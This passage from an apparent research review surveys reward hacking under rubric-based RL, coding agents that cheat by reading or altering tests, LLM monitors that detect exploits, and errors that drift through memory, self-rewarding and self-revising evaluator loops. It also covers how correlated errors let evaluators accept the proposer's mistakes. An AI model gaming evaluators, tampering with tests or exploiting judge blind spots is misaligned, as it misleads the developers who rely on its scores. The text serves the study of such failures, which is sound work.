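In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric, and compared two evaluators. The weaker one, GPT-4o-mini, had agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B had agreed with the panel on 92% of both. The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and was not used in training.

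Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of criteria for which the evaluator had just begun to give credit but which all three panel members rejected. With the weaker evaluator, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the panel rejected most of the proposer's apparent gains. With the stronger evaluator, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

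In 36% of the cases where the evaluator wrongly gave credit, the answer met only some parts of the criterion. In 35%, the answer implied the required point but never stated it, and in 29% the evaluator accepted a related idea in place of the right one. The stronger evaluator made about a seventh as many mistakes, in almost the same proportions. If an ecologist asks for "a saturation term whose constants can be measured in the field", an evaluator may well accept any saturation term, so splitting the criterion in two should help.

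Most of these runs used a proposer with 7 billion weights. In medicine, the researchers repeated the training with the weaker evaluator for proposers with 14 and 32 billion weights. In both cases, the share of wrong credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. Using these larger proposers did not prevent the rise, though the largest current models could behave differently. Each setting had only one training run.

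#### A better evaluator with an incomplete rubric

The stronger evaluator solved only part of the problem. After a model was trained with it on medical questions, the three models on the panel compared the trained model's answers with those of the original. They preferred the trained model on 86% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78% when they judged overall quality without it.

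The answers had gained about one point for completeness on a seven-point scale, but had lost almost three for conciseness and about one each for relevance, factual correctness and overall quality. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and only 9% concerned mistakes or unwanted content. A proposer can collect more of these rewards by writing longer answers. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this a likely explanation but did not test whether rubrics with more penalties would prevent the decline in quality. Their panel members are also language models with their own biases, so the decline is less certain than it would be if the answers had been compared using doctors' judgments.

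#### Loopholes with a known starting date

Researchers usually can't tell when a proposer began to exploit a rubric, because they don't know the true quality of its answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by creating the weakness themselves. They added 0.5 to an evaluator's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a certain layout or praise for itself. They trained Qwen3-4B on the score with the bonus and kept the score without it as a reference.

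In six of eight runs, the combined score kept rising while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell. On HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers, training without the bonus raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

The starting point varied from step 68 to step 478. Early in training, self-praise was less common in good answers than in bad ones, and the proposer took more than 450 steps to exploit it. Features that were equally common in both, or more common in good answers, usually spread much sooner. This fits the idea that exposure matters, since a feature that often accompanies good answers gets rewarded along with them, and the proposer writes it more often before the bonus has had much effect. Six runs are too few to establish the pattern firmly.

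### Detecting exploitation

Language models can also check for exploits. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents 154 difficult programming problems and made it easy to cheat. An agent could open the test file, copy the expected outputs into its program or change the tests. Language-model judges then read each problem and the final program and decided whether the agent had cheated.

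The models did well on problems with clear specifications. GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model made no mistakes that the researchers could find, and GPT-5 made one, a false alarm. On nine problems where the tests rejected some correct answers or were themselves wrong, GPT-5 made four mistakes: two false alarms and two missed cases of cheating. Nearly all of these mistakes were debatable, because it wasn't clear what counted as cheating.

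Only 12 of the 308 programs in this comparison were real cases of cheating, and most of those were on the nine unclear problems. The percentages Gabor and colleagues give for the clear problems amount to one case from OpenAI's Codex and three from Claude Code. They only spot-checked the programs that no automatic method had flagged, so the results could leave out cases that every method missed.

The judges were still more useful than hidden tests. Across three coding agents, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Seven involved cheating, three were shortcuts that worked only for some inputs, and four were real attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Some shortcuts also passed the hidden tests.

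These good results are compatible with the high false-positive rates that Zhao and colleagues measured. The programming judges had to answer a narrow question, and the evidence was in the code they saw, since a program that reads the test file must contain code to do so. The agents also hadn't been trained against these judges. If developers subtracted points whenever a judge detected cheating, the judge would become part of the reward, and training could favour cheating that the judge misses. It may be safer to use such a judge to decide when a person should look at a run or stop it.

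Wang and colleagues tried something similar with an agent that compares answers from early and late in training, forms a hypothesis about what has changed and narrows down when the change began. The agent saw the combined scores but not the bonus. The better version found the exploit in all six runs, and its estimate of when the change began was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the exploit in three of the six runs. A little self-praise can look normal in a single answer, but comparing answers over hundreds of steps shows that it has spread to almost all of them. Because all six runs contained an exploit, the test can't measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

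Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no second evaluator. The proposer writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and software measures how much less likely the same answers would be without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the proposer learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. With the weaker evaluator, the difference stopped shrinking about when the panel's scores peaked, while the evaluator's own scores kept rising almost to the end. Developers could use this check to decide when to stop training, but it measures how well the proposer has learned the rubric and can't reveal gaps in the rubric itself.

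### Patching the evaluator

The simplest repair is a rule that rejects a known bad pattern before it reaches the evaluator. Lyu and colleagues tested this by repeating four runs with one pattern blocked. In two of the runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, which is what a developer who had tested only the evaluator would probably do. The proposer exploited the same pattern as before, because it had not been using the blocked one.

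In the other two, they blocked the pattern the proposer had exploited. The proposer began exploiting a different one only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs. Exposure correctly predicted the first pattern in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the evaluator accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time and the proposer's ordinary answers 26% of the time, so the pattern had almost no advantage.

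Rules against particular phrases are weaker still, because small changes in wording evade them. Zhao and colleagues searched a large text collection for sentences similar to the empty openings they already knew. GPT-4o accepted one of the new sentences on half of the grade-school problems.

A rule about what an answer must contain would be harder to avoid. None of the 14 patterns in the mathematics experiment includes a final answer in the required format, so a program that checked for one would have rejected all 14. The proposer could still write a wrong number, but evaluators are much better at catching those. Lyu and colleagues did not try such a rule, and it wouldn't help much with an essay or a set of equations, where a bad answer can have all the required parts.

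Choosing or training a more resistant evaluator seems more promising. One of the seven evaluators, xVerify-0.5B-I, is a small model trained to compare answers with references. It accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and the proposer never exploited it in six training runs. There is no such evidence from training for the repaired evaluator of Zhao and colleagues, though the evidence for xVerify-0.5B-I covers only the same 14 patterns.

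Newer models are not automatically safe. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 2026, rejected nearly every pattern on the list but accepted a lone bracket on 85% of problems. Qwen3.8-27B, also from 2026, accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems. Developers would have to test each new evaluator with the prompt they intend to use.

Such a test takes little enough compute to do before every training run. In Lyu and colleagues' procedure, the proposer writes 4,000 answers, about 5% as many as in the training run, and the evaluator judges a typical example of each bad pattern on several hundred problems. In their main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within 300 steps.

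That threshold may not hold for longer training. The number of steps before exploitation was roughly 281 divided by the exposure. A pattern that never appears in 4,000 samples could still have an exposure of up to 0.19, at which exploitation would begin after about 1,500 steps. Nobody has tested whether the relationship holds over that many steps. Rare patterns may die out before they are exploited, as many of the seeded ones did.

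It also makes sense to repeat the test during training. In the runs where a new pattern replaced the first winner, the new pattern's exposure was only 0.9 to 1.5 at the start, so a single test at that point would have put it below the threshold.

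## Loops that store or learn from their own verdicts

Suppose an evaluator approves a predator-prey equation that counts crowding among predators twice, under two different names. If the search stopped there, the ecologist would have one faulty equation. But many loops keep and reuse what the evaluator approves. The digital-twin system of Holt and colleagues, for example, shows its best candidates to the proposer. The proposer may then copy the double counting into new equations, which will be judged by the same evaluator that missed the fault before.

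How long the error lasts depends on what the loop stores:

| What the loop stores | What it affects next | What would remove the error |
|---|---|---|
| Approved candidates | The proposer reads them as examples | Deleting the candidate and everything copied from it |
| Lessons drawn from past attempts | The proposer reads them on similar tasks | Deleting the lesson, later versions of it and the attempts it influenced |
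| Approved outputs, as training data | Training changes the model's weights | Retraining, or going back to an earlier copy |
| Revised instructions for the evaluator | The evaluator follows them in every later verdict | Restoring the old instructions and judging past approvals again |

### How a favoured flaw spreads

A simple hypothetical model illustrates how fast such a flaw could spread. Suppose 5% of the stored candidates count crowding twice, and the evaluator scores them slightly higher because they look more detailed. The proposer then copies each flawed candidate 1.5 times as often as a sound one.

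The ratio of flawed to sound candidates starts at 5/95, or about 0.053, and grows by a factor of 1.5 each round. It reaches 0.40 after five rounds, when 29% of candidates are flawed, and 1.35 after eight rounds, when 57% are flawed.

Now add an outside check, such as an ecologist who removes a share r of the flawed candidates each round. If the evaluator's preference multiplies the odds by w, the two effects together give

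odds after n rounds = starting odds × (w(1 − r))^n

| Flawed candidates removed each round | Odds multiply by | Share after 5 rounds | Share after 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 29% | 57% |
| 20% | 1.2 | 12% | 18% |
| 33% | 1.0 | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.2% | 0.5% |

The break-even rate is r = 1 − 1/w, or one third when w is 1.5. A check that catches fewer than a third of the flawed candidates only slows their spread. If the ecologist also throws out 10% of the sound candidates, she has to catch 40% of the flawed ones to break even.

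One thorough clean-up doesn't replace regular checks. If the ecologist removed 90% of the flawed candidates after round eight, their share would fall from 57% to 12%, but five more rounds would bring it back to 50%.

If the evaluator overlooks a flaw but does not prefer it, w equals 1 and the share stays at 5%. Like the exposure formula for training, the calculation depends on both how common a flaw is and how the evaluator treats it.

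In real loops, copies vary, new flaws appear, and in a pool of twelve candidates chance alone can eliminate a flaw or spread it to all of them. The arithmetic shows only that drift is possible, so researchers have to measure quality from outside the loop over successive rounds to show that it happens.

### Past attempts as examples

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that could save each finished task together with their own attempt at it. On a new task, an agent retrieved the most similar saved attempts and used them as examples. One agent wrote code to answer questions about patient records, one planned the path of a car, and one identified attacks on networked devices. All three ran on GPT-4o-mini in the main experiments.

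The researchers compared four rules for saving attempts. Every version started with the same 100 or 180 records. The strictest rule compared each attempt with the correct answer, to stand in for a careful human reviewer. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent got right:

| What the agent saved | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
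| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The language-model evaluator nearly doubled the agent's success rate on patient records. But on driving, the agent did worse with the attempts the evaluator approved than with no new attempts. The agent ended up with almost the same number of driving records under the language model (1,161) as under the exact check (1,178), so the 14-point gap between the two came from which attempts each approved.

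To find out how much the stored errors mattered, Xiong and colleagues repeated the driving runs with the same retrieved examples but replaced the stored paths with the correct ones. When the agent saved everything, or everything the language model approved, its results fell further behind this error-free version as the run went on. The gap closed when the exact check decided what to save. This is good evidence of drift, because the researchers measured success against the true paths and changed only the stored errors.

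To remove bad records, Xiong and colleagues deleted any record that had often served as an example for low-scoring attempts. When the exact check supplied the scores, all three agents improved. When the language model supplied them, its errors affected which records were deleted as well as which were stored. Success on patient records rose slightly, from 31.4% to 32.0%, but driving fell from 37.0% to 34.0% and network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%.

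Deleting rarely used records, which requires no verdict, shrank the memory by 63% to 85% and lowered success by only about one point. But a faulty record that the agent uses often would remain.

### Lessons that outlive their source

An agent can also store lessons from its attempts instead of the attempts. This lets an error return after someone has deleted it. Suppose the proposer follows a stored note to avoid saturation terms, and the loop's record of past attempts fills with equations that lack them. Someone deletes the note, but the evaluator later summarises the record and concludes that successful models have no saturation term.

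In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this "error reproduction". They tested agents on simulated household tasks, online shopping and school science experiments. The simulation reported whether each attempt had succeeded, so no language model had to judge the result. But an agent could still draw the wrong lesson about why it had succeeded or failed.

In one experiment, the agent wrote guidance for the task at hand and then either discarded it or stored it for later. Discarding it gave better results for both models on both kinds of task. With Llama-4-Scout, success on household tasks was 54.7% when the agent discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it stored it, and the difference on shopping tasks was 12 points. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the differences were 3 points on household tasks and 7 points on shopping tasks.

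These results show that storing lessons did harm, but not that errors reproduced themselves. To test for that, Wang and colleagues flagged any lesson whose use was associated with a success rate at least five points lower. In most of six settings, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by 55 points in one setting. However, difficult tasks may draw on the same family of lessons, which would make all of those lessons look harmful. The 55-point difference is also hard to interpret without the number of lessons in each group. Wang and colleagues treat the result as an association consistent with their explanation.

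They also tested an agent on 30 tasks. It solved 20% with deliberately wrong lessons, 23% with no lessons and 40% with correct ones. The difference between wrong lessons and none is about one task, so bad advice may explain only part of the loss from stored lessons. Some of the loss could come from sound advice that the agent applied to the wrong task.

In one case, a shopping agent's success rate rose from 38.7% to 46.0% when an outside model, GPT-5.5, screened each new lesson before the agent stored it. But the version that discarded its lessons reached 56.0%, and adding the approved lessons to that version lowered its rate to 44.0%. Both results are single comparisons with no estimate of uncertainty.

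### One model that answers and judges for training

A model that trains on outputs it has approved can repeat its mistakes without a stored record. "Self-Rewarding Language Models" (Yuan et al., 2024) introduced a well-known form of this training. The model writes several answers to a question and scores them itself. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then adjusts the weights to make a higher-scoring "chosen" answer more likely relative to a lower-scoring "rejected" one, and the updated model repeats the process.

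The same weights produce the answers and the scores, so training on a wrong verdict can change both. If the model prefers equations that count crowding twice, training makes it write more of them and may also make it more confident that they are good. This reasoning doesn't establish how often that happens, and work from 2025 and 2026 has documented other problems more clearly.

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes a loop that stalls because the chosen and rejected answers become more alike in the model's internal representations over successive rounds. The size of a DPO update depends on the difference between them, so the updates shrink towards zero. The paper measured the convergence and derived the shrinking updates mathematically. Its remedy uses past and future versions of the model to keep the two answers different. This restores the training signal but doesn't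 by itself make the verdicts more accurate.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives theoretical guarantees for a version in which the model writes no verdict at all. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it:

r(y | x) = log π(y | x)

Here x is the question, y an answer and π the model's probability. Training on this reward makes likely answers still more likely. Suppose each round squares the odds between two possible answers. A model that starts at 60% for the wrong answer reaches 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. If it had started at 60% for the right answer, it would have reached 96% for that answer instead. Such training can therefore sharpen knowledge the model already has, but it also reinforces mistakes the model is already likely to make. Guarantees for this reward also don't automatically apply to a model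 that writes critiques and scores.

Experiments show that an evaluator that makes many mistakes can still improve a model, though it can also cause drift. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compared 12 evaluators for training Qwen3 models of three sizes. One evaluator was Qwen3 8B, which judged its own answers when it was also the model being trained. Another was the larger Gemma 4 31B, which had an accuracy of 0.85 against reference judges. With Gemma as the evaluator, Qwen3 8B's score on difficult medical questions rose from 0.16 to 0.34.

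On another benchmark, PRBench, the answers grew to nearly the 5,000-token limit. By the end of training, the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of them. In a finance run with GPT-OSS-120B as evaluator, that share had started at 9%. The researchers measured this growth directly. It occurred with every evaluator on PRBench, so self-judging can't be its main cause. The runs all used the same reward and length settings, and none had an effective penalty for moving away from the original model.

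In one run the answers shrank instead, from an average of 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token at step 49. The researchers ran no dedicated test for reward hacking, so these lengths don't show how much undeserved credit the models received. The training result in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* remains the clearest sign that a model's approval of its own answers can diverge from their accuracy.

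### Revising the evaluator during a task

A loop can also change the evaluator itself, for example by adding a rule to its instructions after detecting a problem the evaluator missed. This can correct a blind spot, but it can also lower the standard, so that the proposer appears to improve without doing better work.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify by Doing*, built a system that revises both roles during a single task. It changes only the written instructions, checklists and procedures that each role receives, while the model's weights stay fixed. The evaluator can use tools to inspect the work, for example by opening a spreadsheet and reading the cells behind a total.

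Each task has three rounds with two attempts per round. In the first round, the proposer makes both attempts with its original instructions, and the system selects one. An editor model then suggests changes to the proposer's instructions, the evaluator's, or both. In each later round, the proposer makes one attempt with its current instructions and one with the suggested ones. If the editor has also suggested changes to the evaluator's instructions, the current and suggested versions of the evaluator inspect the same attempts.

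Several rules limit what a wrong verdict can change. The evaluator's instructions stay fixed during each inspection, and the task's requirements never change. A suggested evaluator replaces the current one only if a separate reviewer prefers its report in both orders of presentation. The rule for the proposer is stricter. Its suggested instructions take effect only if the system selects the new attempt they produced, rather than an older one, and that attempt wins two comparisons outright, each in both orders. When the task ends, the system discards all the revised instructions.

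Lin and colleagues tested the system on 600 office workflows from AutomationBench, 97 banking conversations and 133 professional documents from GDPval. All roles used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The first two columns give the share of tasks that passed, and the third gives an average rubric score.

| Version | Workflows | Banking | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3% | 35.1% | 70.8% |
| Best of six, chosen by the original evaluator | 31.2% | 40.5% | 76.8% |
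| Best competing method without outside scores | 33.7% | 45.4% | 80.1% |
| Verify by Doing | 37.0% | 49.5% | 82.4% |
| Without new inspections by the evaluator | 34.3% | 46.0% | 80.5% |
| Without changes to the evaluator | 35.4% | 47.1% | 81.1% |
| A search guided by the benchmark's own scores | 42.6% | 56.4% | 83.6% |

Allowing the evaluator to change added 1.3 to 2.4 points. Results varied by about two points between runs, and there were only three runs, so none of these gains is convincing on its own. In a cleaner test, Lin and colleagues gave the original and revised evaluators the same six attempts at each workflow. The original evaluator's selections passed 31.2% of the time and the revised evaluator's passed 35.8%. Since both chose from the same attempts, the revisions must have improved the evaluator's choices.

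#### Whether the safeguards matter

The ablations don't test this. They remove the inspections or the changes to the evaluator, but every version keeps the strict rule for changing the proposer. No run accepts a change after a single comparison or carries the revised instructions over to the next task.

The record of accepted and rejected changes gives some indirect evidence. Lin and colleagues later used the benchmark's scores to check whether each suggested change to the proposer had improved or worsened its attempt. Verify by Doing had rejected 374 of 419 harmful changes (89%), while the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a competing method that also revises its evaluator, had rejected 121 of 170 (71%). But each system judged its own suggestions, and Verify by Doing produced far more harmful ones, some of which may have been easy to spot. A third method with a looser rule accepted 82% of its suggestions,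 and the accepted changes did harm in 240 cases and good in 198.

Even the strict rule let through 45 harmful changes alongside 156 helpful ones. It can also block good changes. In one task, the proposer had to score customer accounts. The suggested instructions led to a correct result, which the system kept as its output. But in the final comparison, the evaluator treated the difference between a correct score of 50 and an incorrect score of 35 as unimportant because both fell into the same category, so the system rejected the instructions.

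In another case, the rules about instructions could not prevent the error because no instructions changed. The system had selected a correct invoice report in the first two rounds. In the third, the evaluator mistook the time a file was saved for the date of the report, so it put all six invoices into the oldest overdue category. The system then replaced the correct report with a wrong one.

The reset probably limits the damage most reliably, because a bad rule can influence at most two rounds. In the selection model above, two rounds would raise the flawed share from 5% to only 11%. But the reset also discards every useful rule. Lin and colleagues did not test whether their revisions would help on later tasks or remain sound over longer runs.

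### Keeping changes in a live product

Discarding everything isn't always practical. *Sports Agent* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Alibaba that answers questions about sports. The factual accuracy of an earlier, largely static version fell from 88% to 75% in eight weeks. Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to changes around the system. For example, the share of questions that required the database fell from about 63% to 43% after the playoffs. Over six months, the data also gained three new sources, and more than 100 fields changed. The decline is therefore evidence of a fixed system falling out of date, and doesn't show whether an evaluator drifts through its own feedback.

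The new system keeps its revisions from one round to the next. It ties each piece of feedback to an execution trace, a record of the plan, the tools used and the results they returned. If an answer gives the wrong number of goals, the trace can show whether the system searched the wrong source, wrote a bad database query or misread a correct result. A verdict on the answer alone could easily lead to a change in the wrong part of the system.

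Because the changes last, Chen and colleagues wait for related failures to accumulate before editing the instructions. They limit the size of each edit, have it audited independently, replay tasks with it and test for new failures before release. When they simplify the instructions, they switch unused parts off instead of deleting them, so that a mistaken removal is easy to reverse.

The system's overall performance score rose by 10.8 points over 30 rounds of revised instructions. In the live product, the revised version scored 10.5 points higher on factual correctness than the unrevised one and responded 41% faster on average. These comparisons cover the whole system, including a retrained database model in the live version, so they don't show how much the traces or audits contributed.

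Chen and colleagues also report a 158% rise in "response richness", which they measured by average answer length, so the revised system's answers are about 2.6 times as long. Longer answers can include more of what a user needs, but they were a warning sign in the medical training runs of Mahmoud and colleagues. In the sports product, factual correctness rose along with length. This is more encouraging, but it doesn't show that users needed the extra text.

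## Why proposer and evaluator miss the same faults

An evaluator can be right most of the time and still miss most of a particular proposer's mistakes. How many it misses depends on how often the two models go wrong on the same items.

Suppose a proposer answers 100 items and gets 20 wrong. The evaluator misjudges 20 of the 100 answers, either accepting a bad one or rejecting a good one. If the two models' errors are independent, the evaluator is wrong on a fifth of the 20 bad answers and accepts 4 of them. It is right on four fifths of the 80 good answers and accepts 64. Of the 68 accepted answers, 4 (5.9%) are bad.

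Now suppose the errors have a correlation of 0.5. When two models are each wrong with probability p, a correlation of ρ changes the chance that both are wrong on the same item to

P(both wrong) = p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the probability that both models err is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, so in 100 answers the evaluator accepts 12 of the 20 bad ones. Its other 8 errors are rejections of good answers, so it accepts 72 of the 80 good ones. Of the 84 accepted answers, 12 are bad, or 14.3%.

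| Correlation of errors | Bad answers accepted, out of 20 | Good answers accepted, out of 80 | Bad share of accepted answers | Evaluator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 64 | 5.9% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 72 | 14.3% | 80% |
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 20% | 80% |

The evaluator's accuracy is the same in every row, so an engineer who measured only accuracy would not notice the difference between rows. With a correlation of 1, the evaluator is useless because it accepts every proposal.

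Independence can make up for a good deal of inaccuracy. An independent evaluator that is wrong on 40% of items accepts 8 bad answers and 48 good ones, so 14.3% of what it accepts is bad. That is the same share as for the correlated evaluator, which makes half as many errors, although the independent evaluator rejects more good answers.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Most of their evidence comes from multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

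Across 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average across 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

Models agreed on more of their errors when they shared a developer, shared an architecture or were more accurate. On HELM, a shared developer was associated with about 2 more percentage points of agreement. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models. On the Hugging Face data, the three effects were closer in size, at roughly 7 points for a shared developer, 8 for a shared architecture and 5 for accuracy. One pair on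 HELM, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

Models can easily share more wrong answers than random choice would predict, because some wrong options would mislead almost anyone. Mistakes in the answer key can also inflate the measured overlap. If the key is wrong and two models both choose the true answer, they are counted as sharing an error. Such questions make up a larger share of the apparent errors of accurate models. Neither problem would easily explain why models from the same developer agree more than models from different developers do.

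Kim and colleagues then used the most accurate HELM model from each developer as a judge, with its own answers as the answer key. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The overestimate was often larger for models from the judge's own developer. The judges also underestimated models better than themselves, because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions they had answered incorrectly.

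#### A second measure of similarity

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity differently. Their measure, CAPA, covers all the questions, including those that one or both models got right, and subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

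The observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option when each samples its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. The expected agreement is the chance that two independent models with the same accuracies as the real pair would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is 0 when the observed agreement equals the expected agreement, and its maximum is 1.

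The two measures can rank pairs of models in opposite orders. In this invented example, every model answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly and is certain of each answer:

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that both models get wrong | 4 | 20 |
| Of these, questions with the same wrong option | 4 | 10 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 100% | 50% |
| CAPA | 0.08 | 0.71 |

Pair A looks more alike on Kim and colleagues' measure because it ignores how rarely both models are wrong. But if one model in each pair used its own answers to judge the other, it would accept 4 bad answers in pair A and 10 in pair B. CAPA is therefore more relevant to an engineer choosing an evaluator, though it needs questions with fixed options and can't be applied directly to essays or equations.

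Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without reference answers, whether free-text answers from 39 models were correct. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B had answered 51% correctly and Qwen2.5-7B 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and this relationship remained after adjusting for the models' accuracy, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65.

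Goel and colleagues also found, across 130 models, that more capable models from different developers made more similar mistakes. They note that these findings are all correlational. Proving that similarity causes the higher scores would require making a model less similar without making it worse, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

### Shared training, self-preference and learning from a relative

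An evaluator may accept a bad equation from a model in its own family for several reasons. Similar training data and methods may have led both models to make the same mistake, for example about what limits a predator's kills. The evaluator may favour text that resembles its own, whatever the content. Or the developers may have trained the proposer on text written by the evaluator or a close relative, so the proposer learned to produce features that the evaluator tends to reward. These causes are easy to confuse because all three produce high scores for related models.

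#### The same error without seeing the answer

One way to test for a shared error is to hide the proposer's answer and have the evaluator solve the problem itself. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with six small open models and questions about medical images. When a model got a question wrong and tried it again in a fresh context, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79% of cases. A preference for familiar text can't explain this, because the model couldn't see its first answer.

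In the main experiment, each model judged wrong answers from all six models without knowing which model had written each one. All six accepted their own errors more readily than those of the others. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher for a model's own errors, after adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. At these odds, a judge that accepts half of the other models' errors would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

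Some of this could be a model's general preference for its own answers, right or wrong. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models also favoured their own correct answers, but their preference for their own wrong answers was about 7 percentage points stronger. That figure is an average over six models, and no single model's result was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

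Jin and colleagues had each model answer, check and revise its own work over five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the answers that started out wrong were still wrong at the end, and the checker had approved them. The loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers.

#### Preference for its own writing

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) popularised the idea that models favour their own writing. It reported that models better at recognising their own news summaries also preferred them more. But a good model may prefer its own summaries because they are better, and summaries have no answer key to check this against.

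Later researchers therefore used mathematics, coding and factual questions. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a judge compared its own answer with another model's when exactly one of the two was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. When its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom wrong on a problem that the other model gets right.

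A judge that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognise a wrong answer from anyone else, so the 86% may be weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by repeating four earlier studies with a control. Wherever the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, they replaced it with an equally poor answer from a third model and had the judge compare again. If the judge preferred the substitute as often as it had preferred its own answer, authorship had made no difference.

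Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this comparison. On the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less often than it chose other models' inferior summaries. GPT-5 labeled which summaries were inferior, and those labels may contain errors. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own wrong answers 19 points more often than the substitutes, though there were only 50 such questions.

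The other 90% is still a problem for a loop, because the judge chose the worse answer and would have made the same mistake with a different author. Hiding the author's name or paraphrasing the text would do little to prevent such errors. A different evaluator helps only if it can recognise mistakes that the first one can't.

Jin and colleagues found a larger difference between a model's own errors and other models' errors, but they didn't compare each error with an equally wrong substitute. A model may accept its own wrong answer simply because it would give that answer again, whereas it wouldn't have given the other models' wrong answers. The two sets of results are compatible if a model's tendency to repeat an error matters more than who made it, though differences between the tasks could also explain why the results differ.

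#### Training on a relative's outputs

Developers often train a smaller model on answers written by a larger one. *Preference Leakage* (2025) shows that a judge favours such a "student" model when the judge is related to the model that wrote the training answers. The bias was stronger for smaller students and hardest to detect on subjective questions.

An engineer could introduce this problem while trying to avoid self-preference. Suppose she uses an open model from one company as the proposer and a commercial model from another as the evaluator. If the first company trained its model on the second company's outputs, the proposer may write equations and explanations in a style the evaluator rates highly. She can't easily find this out unless the first company publishes its training data.

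### When the evaluator can't recognise a correction

If an ecologist points out an error that both models missed, the proposer can correct it. But the loop may discard the correction if the evaluator doesn't recognise that the new version is better.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested this with 500 difficult questions and good answers. Gemini 3 Flash planted an error in each answer, in four different ways. In one example, a command that should delete inactive users from a database loses its condition and deletes every user. The model also wrote a comment, in the role of a user, explaining how to fix the error.

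Two models then revised the faulty answers, once with the comment and once without it. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of the errors without the comment and 96% with it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed fewer than half without the comment and about four fifths with it.

The researchers next selected the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error, so that a judge ought to prefer it. One judge was the stronger model Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other was the model that had written the revisions:

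| Model that revised the answers | Cases | Correct choices by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correct choices when judging itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 574 | 80.8% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 54.6% | 54.4% |

The stronger judge was clearly better on the small model's cases but had no advantage on the large model's. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the errors Gemini 3 Flash couldn't fix alone were also hard for Gemini 3.1 Pro to detect. The judges could declare a tie, so 54% is better than guessing. Still, a loop that relied on either judge would often fail to keep the correction.

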